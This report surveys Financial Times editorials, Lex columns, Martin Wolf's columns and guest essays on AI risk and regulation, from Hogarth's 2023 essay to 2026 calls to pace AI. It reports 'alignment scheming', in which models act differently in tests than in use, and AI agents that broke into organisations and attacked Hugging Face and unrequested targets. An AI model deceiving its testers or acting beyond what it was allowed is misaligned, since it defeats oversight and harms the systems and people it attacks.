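# Financial Times editorials and columnists on AI risk and regulation

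## Who speaks in the FT's opinion pages, and which laws they judged

The Financial Times (FT) is a British daily newspaper covering business and economics, founded in 1888 and owned since 2015 by the Japanese media group Nikkei. Its editorial line favours free markets, free trade and European integration. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, its opinion writers have taken positions on how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is and how far governments should restrain the firms that build it. Some write about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Others care more about near-term harms from AI already in use or close to it, such as fraud, discrimination and disinformation.

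The FT is not a natural supporter of regulation. Even when it endorsed Labour in the 2024 British general election, it cautioned against the party's "interventionist instincts and fervour for regulation". A call for AI rules on its opinion pages is therefore notable, but how far it reflects the FT's own view depends on who wrote it.

### Editorials, Lex, columns and guest articles

An editorial, or leader in British usage, gives the newspaper's view and appears under the byline "The editorial board" instead of a writer's name. Space for AI is limited because the board covers many subjects. In a single week of November 2025, it wrote about the British Budget, a climate summit, ransom payments to hackers and a peace plan for Ukraine.

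Public information about how the board works is thin and mostly old. In *FT to open up leader column to readers*, an early report on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, the paper's editors choose the topics of forthcoming leaders and, as an experiment, invite readers to comment on them first. Specialist staff do at least some of the writing, and the paper takes responsibility for it. RSA's *Jonathan Ford*, a speaker profile, lists Ford as chief leader writer from January 2010, and RTS's *Chief Business Columnist and Associate Editor, Financial Times* includes editorials in the work of John Gapper, who also writes a signed column. None of these sources shows who sat on the board when it discussed AI or how its members settled their disagreements.

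Lex is also unsigned, so it is easy to mistake for an editorial. It is a column of business and investment commentary with its own staff, and it came to the FT in 1945 from a rival, the Financial News. In 2005, nine people wrote it from London, New York and Tokyo (Morgan, 2005, *FT's Lex expands*). A Lex note on an AI law is written by people who specialise in judging companies, and it is not a statement of the editorial board's position.

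Columnists write under their own names and speak only for themselves. The two who matter most here are Martin Wolf and John Thornhill. Wolf is the FT's chief economics commentator, the title the paper used in January 2026 in the notes to a podcast, *Martin Wolf on the economy in 2026*. Mounk also introduces him as associate editor in *Martin Wolf on Why Trump’s Economic Revolution Never Happened*. Thornhill became the paper's first innovation editor in January 2016, a job that then included overseeing the global comment team, according to The Drum's *Financial Times appoints first ever innovation editor to maximise digital presence* (2016). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with data and AI, describes him as innovation editor, technology columnist and founder of Sifted, an FT-backed site about European start-ups. That profile is undated, so it does not show which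 post he holds in late 2026.

Some people have held more than one of these roles. Thornhill was once a Lex columnist, according to KPMG's *John Thornhill*, and Ford wrote for Lex before he wrote leaders. Similarities between a column and an editorial may simply mean that colleagues talk to each other or that one person wrote both, and they do not make the column the paper's position.

Guest articles come from outsiders. They show what the editors thought worth printing, which may be something the editors disagree with.

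### Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI"

The best-known piece on AI risk to appear in the FT is a guest article. On 13 April 2023 the paper published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, a long magazine essay by Ian Hogarth, and identified him as an investor and co-author of the annual "State of AI" report. Al-Sibai's *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God* correctly called it an op-ed by an investor. But when a reader recommended the essay on one discussion forum, another had to point out that Hogarth was not an FT journalist.

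Hogarth begins with a London dinner party where an AI researcher told him that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task humans can, was possible "from now onwards". He fears a superintelligent computer that develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world, which he prefers to call "God-like AI". He concedes that no such system existed and that estimates of when one would arrive ranged from a decade to half a century or more.

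Hogarth then argues that work on alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that match human values, had not kept up with the growth in computation and investment. The computation used to train the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, and investment had risen from $23mn for a single AGI start-up in 2012 to a cumulative $20bn for at least eight organisations in 2023. His survey for 2021 found fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the main AGI laboratories. They made up about 2 per cent of staff at DeepMind and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Nor could anyone show in advance what a larger model would do. He notes that physicists calculated before the first nuclear test in 1945 that the bomb would almost certainly not set fire to the atmosphere, whereas AI developers had no comparable calculation.

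He warns of both existential risk and near-term harms. The passage Longreads excerpted when recommending the essay describes "two paths to disaster", one that is already hurting particular groups of people and one that threatens all life on Earth. He illustrates the second with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the UN asks an AI to reduce the acidity of the oceans without producing toxic by-products or harming fish. The system finds a catalyst that meets every condition but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

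Hogarth proposes two regimes. Narrowly useful AI would go through trials similar to those regulators require for new medicines. Attempts at God-like AI would be regulated like experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which governments have at times suspended. In a thought experiment called "The Island", experts work on such systems only inside a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. Attempts to build them anywhere else are illegal, and no system is released for commercial use until it is "provably safe". His model for running the facility is Cern, the intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva. He also wanted governments to question the heads of AI companies under oath and, during 2023, to regulate access to the most advanced hardware before the next generation of models.

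The Island depends mostly on its requirement that systems be "provably safe". Hogarth calls alignment an unsolved problem in a field that is still largely pre-scientific. By his account, then, nobody could have met that requirement in 2023, and The Island would have worked as a ban of unknown length on selling such systems. He also says little about how states would detect a laboratory that ignored the ban, beyond conceding that any such plan needs extraordinary coordination between companies and countries.

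Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and held a small stake in Anthropic, one of the companies in the race he wanted to slow. He pledged to stop funding companies that added to that race. Two months later the British government made him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, a new body for AI safety research with an initial £100 million. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including the sale of personal holdings. The appointment gave him a way to bring his views into policy, but they remained his own and not the FT's.

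Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected to the phrase "God-like". She told a US Senate forum that such religious language polarises debate and gets in the way of dealing with actual risks. She compared it with the fear that Cern's particle collider would make a black hole and swallow the Earth. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists had a tested theory for assessing the collider, and Hogarth's complaint is that there isn't one for AI. Omaar did accept that policymakers had to take the possibility of AGI seriously because they couldn't tell which experts were right.

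Other guest writers made different proposals. In October 2023 the FT ran a piece by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. As Omaar reports it, they wanted an international panel to establish the facts about AI before lawmakers rushed into "over-regulating". Another opinion piece, *It’s time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*, used the comparison with medicines to argue that governments should require safety tests for the largest models. The guest pieces variously called for a near-prohibition, a fact-finding panel and a testing regime, so they can't all be taken as the newspaper's own position.

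### The laws and orders

The legal measures that the FT's opinion writers judged differ over whether the law should regulate what people do with AI or the building of the most powerful models, whatever their use. Hogarth's two regimes raise the same question. Some of these measures were still changing in 2026, so for the European timetable and the American dispute over state laws, the dates below give the last confirmed step, which may no longer be current in December 2026.

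The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly regulates uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and puts duties on "high-risk" ones, including recruitment and credit decisions. It also covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those trained using more than 10^25 computing operations. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models that August, with most of the high-risk rules due in August 2026.

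Shortly before the second of those dates, the heads of large European companies asked Brussels for a two-year pause. *Asimov's assertions on AI were never more relevant* (Abramova, 2025), a letter responding to the FT's news report of 3 July, names Airbus and BNP Paribas among the companies. Abramova granted that their worry about competitiveness was valid but rejected the idea that regulation is inherently obstructive, and asked for rules focused on high-risk applications. Readers' letters, like guest articles, represent only the views of those who sign them. The European Commission refused a pause that July, but in November 2025 it proposed delaying the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety law.

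American measures targeted the models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about any training run above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. In his essay, Hogarth put the largest model of 2022 at about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of that threshold. The reporting duties rested on a statute, the Defense Production Act, but a president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress, and President Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

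California's SB 1047 would have written much heavier duties into law. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney-general could have sued developers who failed to comply.

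Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the FT's editorial board commented on the decision. Newsom objected mainly to the bill's thresholds, arguing that a model's size and cost are poor guides to danger. He said a small specialised model might do as much harm as a large one, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. Supporters of the bill could reply that unforeseen capabilities will most likely appear first in the largest models, before anyone knows where people will use them. A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

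New York's RAISE Act, the subject of a Lex column, has two versions, and a comment on one may not apply to the other. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's SB 53. The agreed version mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and it cuts the maximum penalty to $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

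In the same month, on 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order against state laws of this sort. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it found onerous. It also put some states' broadband funding at risk and called for a draft federal statute that would override state rules. Using federal power to override or block state laws is called preemption. An executive order cannot by itself strike down a state statute; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The Senate had already rejected an attempt at preemption in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

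### What a reader without a subscription can see

The FT sells its archive by subscription, and much of it was unavailable for this report. Some texts are free in full. Hogarth's essay circulates in reposts, and the Irish Times carries columns by Wolf, including *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026). Other texts are free only in part. Stanford University's page for the article on mandatory testing has the first three paragraphs and a link to ft.com. Some texts were available only as quotations, which people had selected for their own reasons.

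This skews the evidence. Another outlet also publishes Wolf's columns, but the editorial board's pieces mostly appear only in the FT, so his views are easier to follow over time than the board's. Alarming pieces, such as Hogarth's, also circulate more widely than measured ones. Two dated columns can show that a writer changed position, but showing that the FT as a whole grew more worried about AI between 2023 and 2026 would require a complete run of its editorials. Even in a year with no freely available editorial on existential risk, the board may have published several behind the paywall.

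## Unsigned editorials and the Lex column on AI rules

### The editorial on California's veto

In October 2024, shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the FT's editorial board published a leader on his decision. The leader is not freely available, so this account relies on phrases that two critics quoted in published replies. Those phrases show roughly what the board wanted but not how it argued for it.

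The Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re* (2024) came from a Washington group that campaigned for AI safety laws. It quotes the board as writing that it would "be better if safety rules were hashed out and enacted" at federal level, and as wanting to "rework the proposed rules". The other reply came from Hodan Omaar, the think-tank analyst who had objected to the phrase "God-like". According to her employer's summary, Omaar agreed with the board that getting AI regulation right was worth the effort but criticised its suggestion that lawmakers "rework and clarify vague rules". The two "rework" quotations differ, perhaps because they come from different sentences or because one critic quoted loosely, but in both the board wanted lawmakers to revise the rules rather than abandon them.

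The board's view on limiting regulation to "high-risk environments" is less clear. The Center for AI Policy puts those words in quotation marks and rejects the idea, but Newsom had used the same words in his veto message. The board may have endorsed the idea or only reported it, and the group may even have been quoting Newsom directly. The surviving phrases also don't show whether the board thought he was right to veto the bill.

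Omaar objects that legislators don't know enough about how harms from AI arise and change in the real world, and that they can't make up for this by adjusting metrics, adding safeguards or redefining terms. This argument works better against SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations than against its duty to take "reasonable care". The duty was vague, but lawmakers could have clarified it by listing the precautions that would count. The threshold was already exact, and the doubt was whether models above it were the dangerous ones, which better drafting can't settle.

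But some rules would help to produce the information that Omaar says is missing. SB 1047 would have required safety plans and outside audits. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* explains that Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the law to start by making companies disclose what they know, so that lawmakers can use the evidence to write stricter rules, such as mandatory testing. Amodei shares some of Omaar's caution and warns that overly prescriptive laws can become "safety theater". But if he is right, a lack of information is a reason to pass a disclosure law. California passed one, SB 53, a year later, and to that extent the board's advice to rework the rules proved practical.

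The drawback is the time this takes. Transformer points out that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and SB 53 did not pass until September 2025, while Amodei himself expected "powerful AI" within one or two years. If a light disclosure law takes almost three years, binding rules based on what it reveals may come too late. About a year of that delay came from the veto of SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024.

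The Center for AI Policy also complained mainly about delay. It described SB 1047 as America's best opportunity so far to set rules for AI, and said the bill's backers had worked with industry and amended it several times. It agreed with the board that federal rules would be better, but argued that the states couldn't wait for a Congress busy with an election. The board's quoted words don't rule out that position, since someone can prefer a federal law and still accept a state law until one arrives. The group's doubts about Congress proved sound, because in December 2025 President Trump was still only calling for a draft federal statute. But California passed a lighter law the year after SB 1047, so the federal delay doesn't show that the state should have passed the original bill unchanged.

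The group also argued that regulators can't confine advanced AI to "high-risk environments" because it is a general-purpose tool. It gave the example of a model built to translate documents that ends up controlling a power grid, weapons systems or stock markets. The example is poor because someone would have to connect the model to the grid, and a rule for high-risk environments would then apply. The argument works better for harms that don't begin with a decision to install AI somewhere sensitive. A person who asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a weapon is not using it in a high-risk environment. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, might also break into a network where nobody meant to deploy it. Rules for hospitals and power companies would do little to make the developer prevent either harm.

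### Lex on New York's bill

The Lex writers defended state laws more strongly than any surviving phrase from the board's leader. Their June 2025 column, *It is time AI started to play by the rules*, is available in full on the Financial Times' Chinese site. It mainly discusses New York's RAISE Act, which legislators had just passed but the governor had not yet signed. The writers concede that such proposals have "wrinkles", could slow innovation and may end up "ageing like milk", but they judge the proposals better than doing nothing.

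They describe SB 1047 as a bill that would have made developers "come clean" about the potential for large-scale harm. This makes it sound like a disclosure law, but its duties went well beyond disclosure. They describe New York's bill more exactly, noting its requirement that large developers withhold any model that posed an "unreasonable risk".

According to the column, the risks had grown since Newsom's veto. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could build powerful models cheaply. Models that reason through complex problems were replacing those that only gave quick answers, and developers were rushing to build agents. The DeepSeek example is a problem for the column's conclusion, because New York's bill applied to large developers, and a law of that kind will miss some of the danger if developers can build powerful models on small budgets. Newsom had made a similar objection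 to SB 1047.

For evidence of harm, the writers cited a report that a group of Californian AI experts had published that week. The report included the finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. The column does not mention that the comparison came from a written test about practical laboratory problems. The result is good evidence that o3 had expert knowledge, but it does not show that an untrained person could use that knowledge to make a virus. The writers also cite the report for the claim that evidence of models' ability to help make chemical or nuclear weapons was "emerging in real time".

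The Financial Times took a second concern from the same report, "alignment scheming", which it explained as models following orders in the laboratory but not "in the wild". If a model can do this, a developer's tests before release may be misleading. That would also weaken New York's bill, because developers could hardly withhold a model over an unreasonable risk that their tests had missed. Most of the evidence in mid-2025, though, came from experiments designed to provoke such behaviour, so it gave reason to worry about tests but was much weaker evidence of how models behaved in ordinary use.

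The column argues mainly against Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI and wanted rules to target the users of AI instead of the models. Lex replies that this "lacks logic" when developers design agents to act with minimal input from users. That reply is a little hasty, because a company that uses an agent could still be liable for what it does, much as an employer can be liable for an employee. But that company may be unable to predict or correct a fault in the model, and the developer is better placed to do both. The case for regulating models therefore depends more on who can prevent the harm than on how much input users give.

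Lex also reported, without naming its source, that a lobby group founded by Andreessen Horowitz had proposed that New York exempt any developer with AI-specific revenue of $50bn or less. The column says this would have spared OpenAI, Meta and Google, "in other words, everyone of substance". Google would have qualified because the limit counted only AI-specific revenue. Its total revenue was several times $50bn, but most of it came from advertising. A company's legal duties would also have depended partly on how its accountants divided up its sales.

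The column, which is written for investors, ends by arguing that Big Tech should reconsider its opposition because guardrails protect shareholders too. It cites the losses of Lehman Brothers and AIG shareholders in the 2008 financial crisis. This is only partly convincing. Shareholders can lose no more than they put in, while the public bears the rest of the damage from a catastrophe, so a company's owners may rationally accept more danger than everyone else would. The argument is stronger for a pension fund that owns shares across the whole market, because a disaster at one AI company could damage its other investments as well.

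The writers saw "scant likelihood" of meaningful federal rules, so they preferred a messy set of state laws to leaving the matter to chance. This is consistent with the board's 2024 preference for federal rules, since a state law can be the second-best choice. It does not show that the board had come to agree with Lex. The writers also expected bargaining over the New York bill, and Governor Hochul agreed to a much lighter version that December, so the column is not a verdict on the law the state finally adopted.

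### The editorials of 2026

The freely available record of the board's views for 2026 is mostly headlines. QOSHE, a website that collects links to newspaper columns, lists seven pieces about AI between March and June under "The FT View", the FT's label for its editorials, each with a headline and a one-line summary. These give the board's conclusions at most, and readers can only guess at the reasons from the events of the time.

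The editorial listed for 17 April is headlined "The risks of Mythos are no myth". According to its summary line, America trusts the AI industry too much to police itself. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview that month, a model that could reportedly find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company decided by itself not to release the model widely. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an article on the American law and security site Just Security, argues that no regulator had the authority to require this decision and that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model widely. The FT's editorial board seems to have shared this concern.

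In May the White House came close to a modest response, an executive order setting up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release. It invited the heads of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign the order, then called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Trump said he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) remarked that the order disclaimed any mandatory authority and still could not survive "a few last-minute calls".

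The board's next editorial on the subject, "Preventing a 'Chernobyl moment' in AI", is listed for 27 May, less than a week after the cancellation. According to its summary line, a White House order on testing frontier models would be "a significant first step". A voluntary review depends on companies choosing to take part, so the order would have only partly answered the board's April complaint. The words "first step" suggest that the board knew this, though the summary line doesn't specify a second. By comparing AI to Chernobyl, the board may have been warning of the disaster itself, or of a public reaction that would set the technology back for decades, as happened to nuclear power in some countries.

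Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. Under it, companies share new frontier models with the government for voluntary evaluation, to guard against catastrophic cyberattacks on America's "vital functions". Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* presents this as a sharp change for an administration whose vice-president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in early 2025. Axios reports that the order also expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. No known editorial discusses the signed version, so it is unclear whether the board considered this weaker order the first step it had asked for.

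Ten days later the administration took a much harder line with Anthropic, placing its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. Critics said this amounted to the licensing that the administration's own order had ruled out. The controls also showed that Washington had more power over the release of a model than the Just Security article had suggested, at least over foreign customers' access. The editorial listed for 16 June calls the controls "capricious", and its summary line warns that an opaque policy risks hampering AI development.

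Within two months, the board had complained first that the government left too much to the industry and then that it had interfered badly. These complaints are compatible, because "capricious" and "opaque" are criticisms of how officials used their power, and a published rule with clear criteria would avoid both faults. But the June summary line is about harm to AI development and doesn't mention safety. The board may have thought these controls unjustified however officials had explained them, and a headline and one sentence aren't enough evidence to tell.

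The other four editorials on the list have less to do with laws on AI safety. One, from March, calls limits on lethal autonomous weapons urgent, in response to the use of AI in warfare and the conflict with Iran. Another, from 10 June, says Trump's idea of a fund to share the gains from AI is good politics but bad economics. The remaining two are about machine-written text and the ethics of AI. The only Lex piece on the list is about whether spending on data centres will end in a "$9tn bust".

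The board returned to the control of AI in August with the Financial Times' *ترويض جموح الذكاء الاصطناعي* (roughly "Taming AI's wildness", 2026). Al Bayan, a Dubai newspaper that carries FT articles in Arabic, printed the editorial under the board's name on 10 August. It opens by stating that the most advanced models are slipping their restraints, and refers to the disclosure that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into organisations. Rules limited to high-risk environments handle such cases worst, because the agent causes harm in a place where nobody chose to install it. The opening lines don't show whether the board drew that conclusion or what remedy it proposed.

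No editorial has been found on the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order of 2023, or Trump's order of December 2025 against state AI laws, and no editorial on AI from 2023 could be confirmed as the board's. QOSHE's list is little help because nearly all of it dates from March 2026 or later, after all three measures, so the board may have written about any of them.

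## Martin Wolf's columns on the dangers of AI and the case for slowing it

Martin Wolf was at first fatalistic about AI. In *The threat and promise of artificial intelligence*, Wolf (2023) noted that Britain had 3.3mn horses in 1900 and has about 75 per cent fewer now, and asked whether humans might also become an outmoded technology. He ended the column by comparing humanity to Doctor Faustus, who would make almost any bargain for knowledge and power. He wrote, "We will not halt this revolution either." By September 2026, he supported slowing AI down.

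### After Davos and DeepSeek

In January 2025 Wolf attended the World Economic Forum in Davos, just after China's DeepSeek had startled the markets. He found DeepSeek unsurprising in *We will have to learn to live with machines that can think* (2025), arguing that knowledge spreads and so "no country is going to monopolise these new technologies".

Wolf was unsure how intelligent AI would become. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had told the forum to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacentre". Wolf proposed testing for genius by seeing whether an AI that knew all the physics up to 1906, and nothing later, could produce Einstein's general theory of relativity. Even if AI fell short of that, he expected remarkable effects, including faster medical progress. But terrorists and hostile states might also use AI, and governments might use it to watch everyone.

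Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, argued at Davos for effective global limits on the use of AI. Wolf thought China and the US were unlikely to cooperate on such limits, partly because they disagree about how to use these technologies. He ended with the *Dune* novels, in which humanity destroys its thinking machines. He wrote that concern about such machines might prove wise, but that AI was already out of Pandora's box.

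The column recommends no policy, and its point about DeepSeek makes one harder to design. If knowledge spreads this easily, companies elsewhere can keep developing the technology even if one country restrains its own companies or two countries agree on limits.

### The dangers and the treaty

Wolf is much more alarmed in his column of 10 June 2026, *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*. He concludes that AI is "definitely dangerous", that governments should certainly try to regulate it and that they will probably fail. Some people had told him he had no right to comment because he was not an expert. He answers that all citizens of a democracy may debate dangerous technologies, as they did the atomic bomb, and that the "tech titans" have lost any right to decide alone because of the harm done by social media.

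Wolf sorts the harms into three classes. One is a collapse in fundamental human values, where his main worry is accountability. Javier Milei, Argentina's president, had announced "the non-human corporation", a company that AI could run without people. The law already treats companies as persons, but a chief executive who commits a crime can go to prison, and Wolf can't see who would be held responsible in a company with no people. He asks the same about war crimes once AI directs robot armies. He also argues that AI neither feels nor suffers, but his case doesn't need this point, since courts fine companies even though they feel nothing either. Accountability depends on whether a person who could have prevented the harm has to answer for it.

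The second class consists of specific dangers, above all cyber attacks and lethal pathogens. Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model had given a glimpse of the cyber threat, and Wolf points out that almost everything people rely on depends on computer systems. He says least about the third class, widespread disruption, and returns to it in his next column.

Wolf cites the historian Niall Ferguson to explain why control is so difficult. Ferguson thinks a handful of firms are in an arms race with each other while Washington and Beijing are in another. He thinks the contest with China largely explains why Washington lets its companies compete unchecked. He therefore calls a US-China agreement a necessary condition for controlling the companies' "mafia-like" competition.

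Ferguson's "necessary" is too strong for regulation in general. California and New York passed their laws without waiting for Beijing, and within days of Wolf's column the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. But the state laws mostly require disclosure, and the export controls limited who could use the models, not how fast Anthropic could build the next ones. Ferguson's claim is much more plausible for a rule that slowed American companies, because they would first reply that China was catching up.

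Wolf wants the US and China to agree on "some sort of AI disarmament treaty", which he thinks could make everybody feel more secure. He doesn't say what either country would give up.

### Whether the nuclear comparison holds for software

Wolf defends comparing AI with nuclear weapons by arguing that AI might also do great harm. That is a reason to want control, but it doesn't show that the methods of nuclear arms control would work for AI. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make, and inspectors can count missiles. A finished AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can easily copy, and no treaty could recall the copies people have already downloaded. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, reports that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model that is free to modify, three billion times in six months.

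The comparison works better for models that nobody has built yet. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres full of specialised chips. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* suggests that this infrastructure complicates any effort to monitor or enforce a slowdown. Its size should make monitoring easier, since a building that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide. But the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and inspectors would need access to the companies' systems to tell the difference. Each government would then be letting its rival near some of its most valuable secrets.

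A closer precedent may be the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, since germs, like software, are easy to copy and have many peaceful uses. The convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after signing it. Nuclear diplomacy was also slow, taking eighteen years to get from the first atomic test to the first treaty limiting such tests, while Wolf complains that technologists are moving at "extraordinary speed".

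A narrower treaty might be more likely to succeed. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, doubts that AI is close to an "intelligence explosion", but he worries about a closed loop in which AI improves AI without human involvement. He considers that loop a more tractable target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power. Banning it would give Wolf's negotiators a definite target, but the ban would be harder to verify than a limit on chips.

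### Trying when failure is likely

Wolf expects talks to fail, but his advice to try them can still be sound. If talks had one chance in ten of preventing a catastrophe, they would be worth years of diplomats' time. His forecast would be a stronger reason not to try if a failed attempt did harm, for instance if America kept its promises while China secretly broke them. A treaty that binds both countries carries less of this risk than restraint by one, but only to the extent that each can check the other's compliance.

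Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, shares Wolf's pessimism, although he favours continued AI progress. He has long doubted that governments would do much to delay it, citing the record of social media regulation, political polarisation and competition with China. But by August he thought fear of self-improving AI might cause a slowdown. Wolf had hoped for something similar in June, writing that public worry might make room for regulation.

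If the treaty will probably not happen, governments have more reason to adopt measures that work without it. Wolf's next column proposes several.

### Liability, testing and sharing the gains

*We have to manage the AI revolution* appeared in The Irish Times on 17 June and is carried in full by FT中文网, the FT's Chinese site. Wolf is unsure how fast AI will change work. He cites the International Labour Organization's estimate that only 3.3 per cent of global employment is in the category most exposed to generative AI, but also cites the investor Vinod Khosla, who is certain that AI will do 80 per cent of the economically valuable work in 80 per cent of jobs. Wolf thinks scepticism is justified but agrees with Khosla on the need to prepare, since "uncertainty justifies readiness, not complacency".

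Wolf first argues that the people who program AI, the managers who sell it and the institutions that use it must be accountable for its decisions. He wants "owners, managers and officials" to face criminal and civil penalties for the damage it causes. The inclusion of owners is surprising, but making them liable would weaken the incentive that limited liability gives them to take risks with public safety. Wolf doesn't say whether he means everyone who holds a few shares through a pension fund or only those who control the company, and it would be hard to justify punishing ordinary savers.

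Liability also comes after the damage, and no company could pay for an engineered pandemic. Wolf therefore wants new AI software to go through pre-release testing as well, something like what regulators require for medicines. Given what happened with social media, he refuses to rely on the "moral sense and self-restraint" of developers. Unlike Hogarth, he doesn't reserve such testing for narrowly useful AI. A drug trial tests one product against particular illnesses, whereas people will use a general model for purposes its testers never imagined. Tests could catch a known danger, such as help with making pathogens, but would reveal less about how a model behaves in situations that nobody tried.

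Because companies compete across borders, Wolf wants the testing and liability rules to be global, ideally with China and the US as the "keystones" of the agreement. He is also fairly warm about the EU, which he calls the regulator of "first (or last) resort", and says people around the world trust it to regulate AI better than China or the US. He doesn't mention the AI Act by name or discuss its rules.

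Wolf's last proposal is that "a good part" of the extra income and wealth from AI must be shared, because he sees a good chance that AI will eventually devastate the labour market and concentrate power in a tiny number of businesses and people, who could then threaten democracy. He names no tax, fund or form of public ownership. A week earlier, the editorial board had called Trump's idea of a fund to share the gains bad economics, and this column does not make clear whether Wolf agreed.

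### The September calls for a slower pace

In the June column, Wolf quoted a post in which Anthropic said that slowing AI development, if it were possible, would probably be a good thing. He replied that the company was in a race and could not control its competitors. Three months later, some of those competitors said they agreed with Anthropic.

The change was visible before the best-known statements. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On 6 September, Sloan (2026) cited this remark in *Pacing consensus* as a sign of agreement across the industry. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls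 for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had already signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Mu Yang, writing on the Chinese business site Huxiu, summarises his two main reasons. The first was that AI was now helping to build its successors and might outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, and attacked targets nobody had asked them to. Amodei estimated that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

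Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories, American companies and their allies would coordinate a limit on the speed of AI development, and global coordination would follow in stages. Elon Musk, who days earlier had dismissed Coxon's warning as a "psy op", wrote that Amodei was right. OpenAI's Sam Altman also agreed. Ingham (2026), in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*, reported that OpenAI was postponing its stock market flotation until 2027.

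Wolf's column followed on 21 September, the same month his colleague John Thornhill wrote about control of AI. The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026) says in its summary line that slowing innovation will be hard, "both practically and politically", but is the right decision. The line gives Wolf's conclusion but not his reasons, so any reply to the objections below has to come from his earlier columns.

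### China, the leading firms and the size of the slowdown

Leavy objects that a slowdown would let China win the race. He thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the free models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan would hurt America in both contests. Wolf used a similar argument in his 2023 column, recalling that the Chinese empire stopped projecting naval power in 1433, and that other countries carried on and eventually defeated it. Amodei, too, had argued in an earlier essay that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies slowed down.

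In June 2026 Wolf answered this objection by arguing that the rules must be global and include China. That meets the objection if China agrees, but he doesn't say what America should do if it refuses. Amodei's answer is to protect the American lead by denying China chips and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American models. The two answers are in tension because China has little reason to trust a partner that is trying to hold it back, although the offer of chips might persuade it to negotiate.

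Others suspect the companies' motives. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post about the June statement, calls it "pretty convenient" to want competitors to pause while billions of dollars are coming in. Mu Yang notes that Anthropic's growth was slowing shortly before its planned flotation, and suspects both that the danger is real and that the leaders want to make their lead permanent. A self-interested warning can still be true, but the self-interest is a good reason to let someone other than the companies set the terms. In June the programmer Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), suggested that to show its sincerity, the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and give everyone else access. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite.

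Wolf has no direct answer to this, and it should trouble him because he fears the concentration of power in a few companies. A slowdown run by those companies could lock in their dominance. Sharing their profits would spread the money but leave them in control of the technology.

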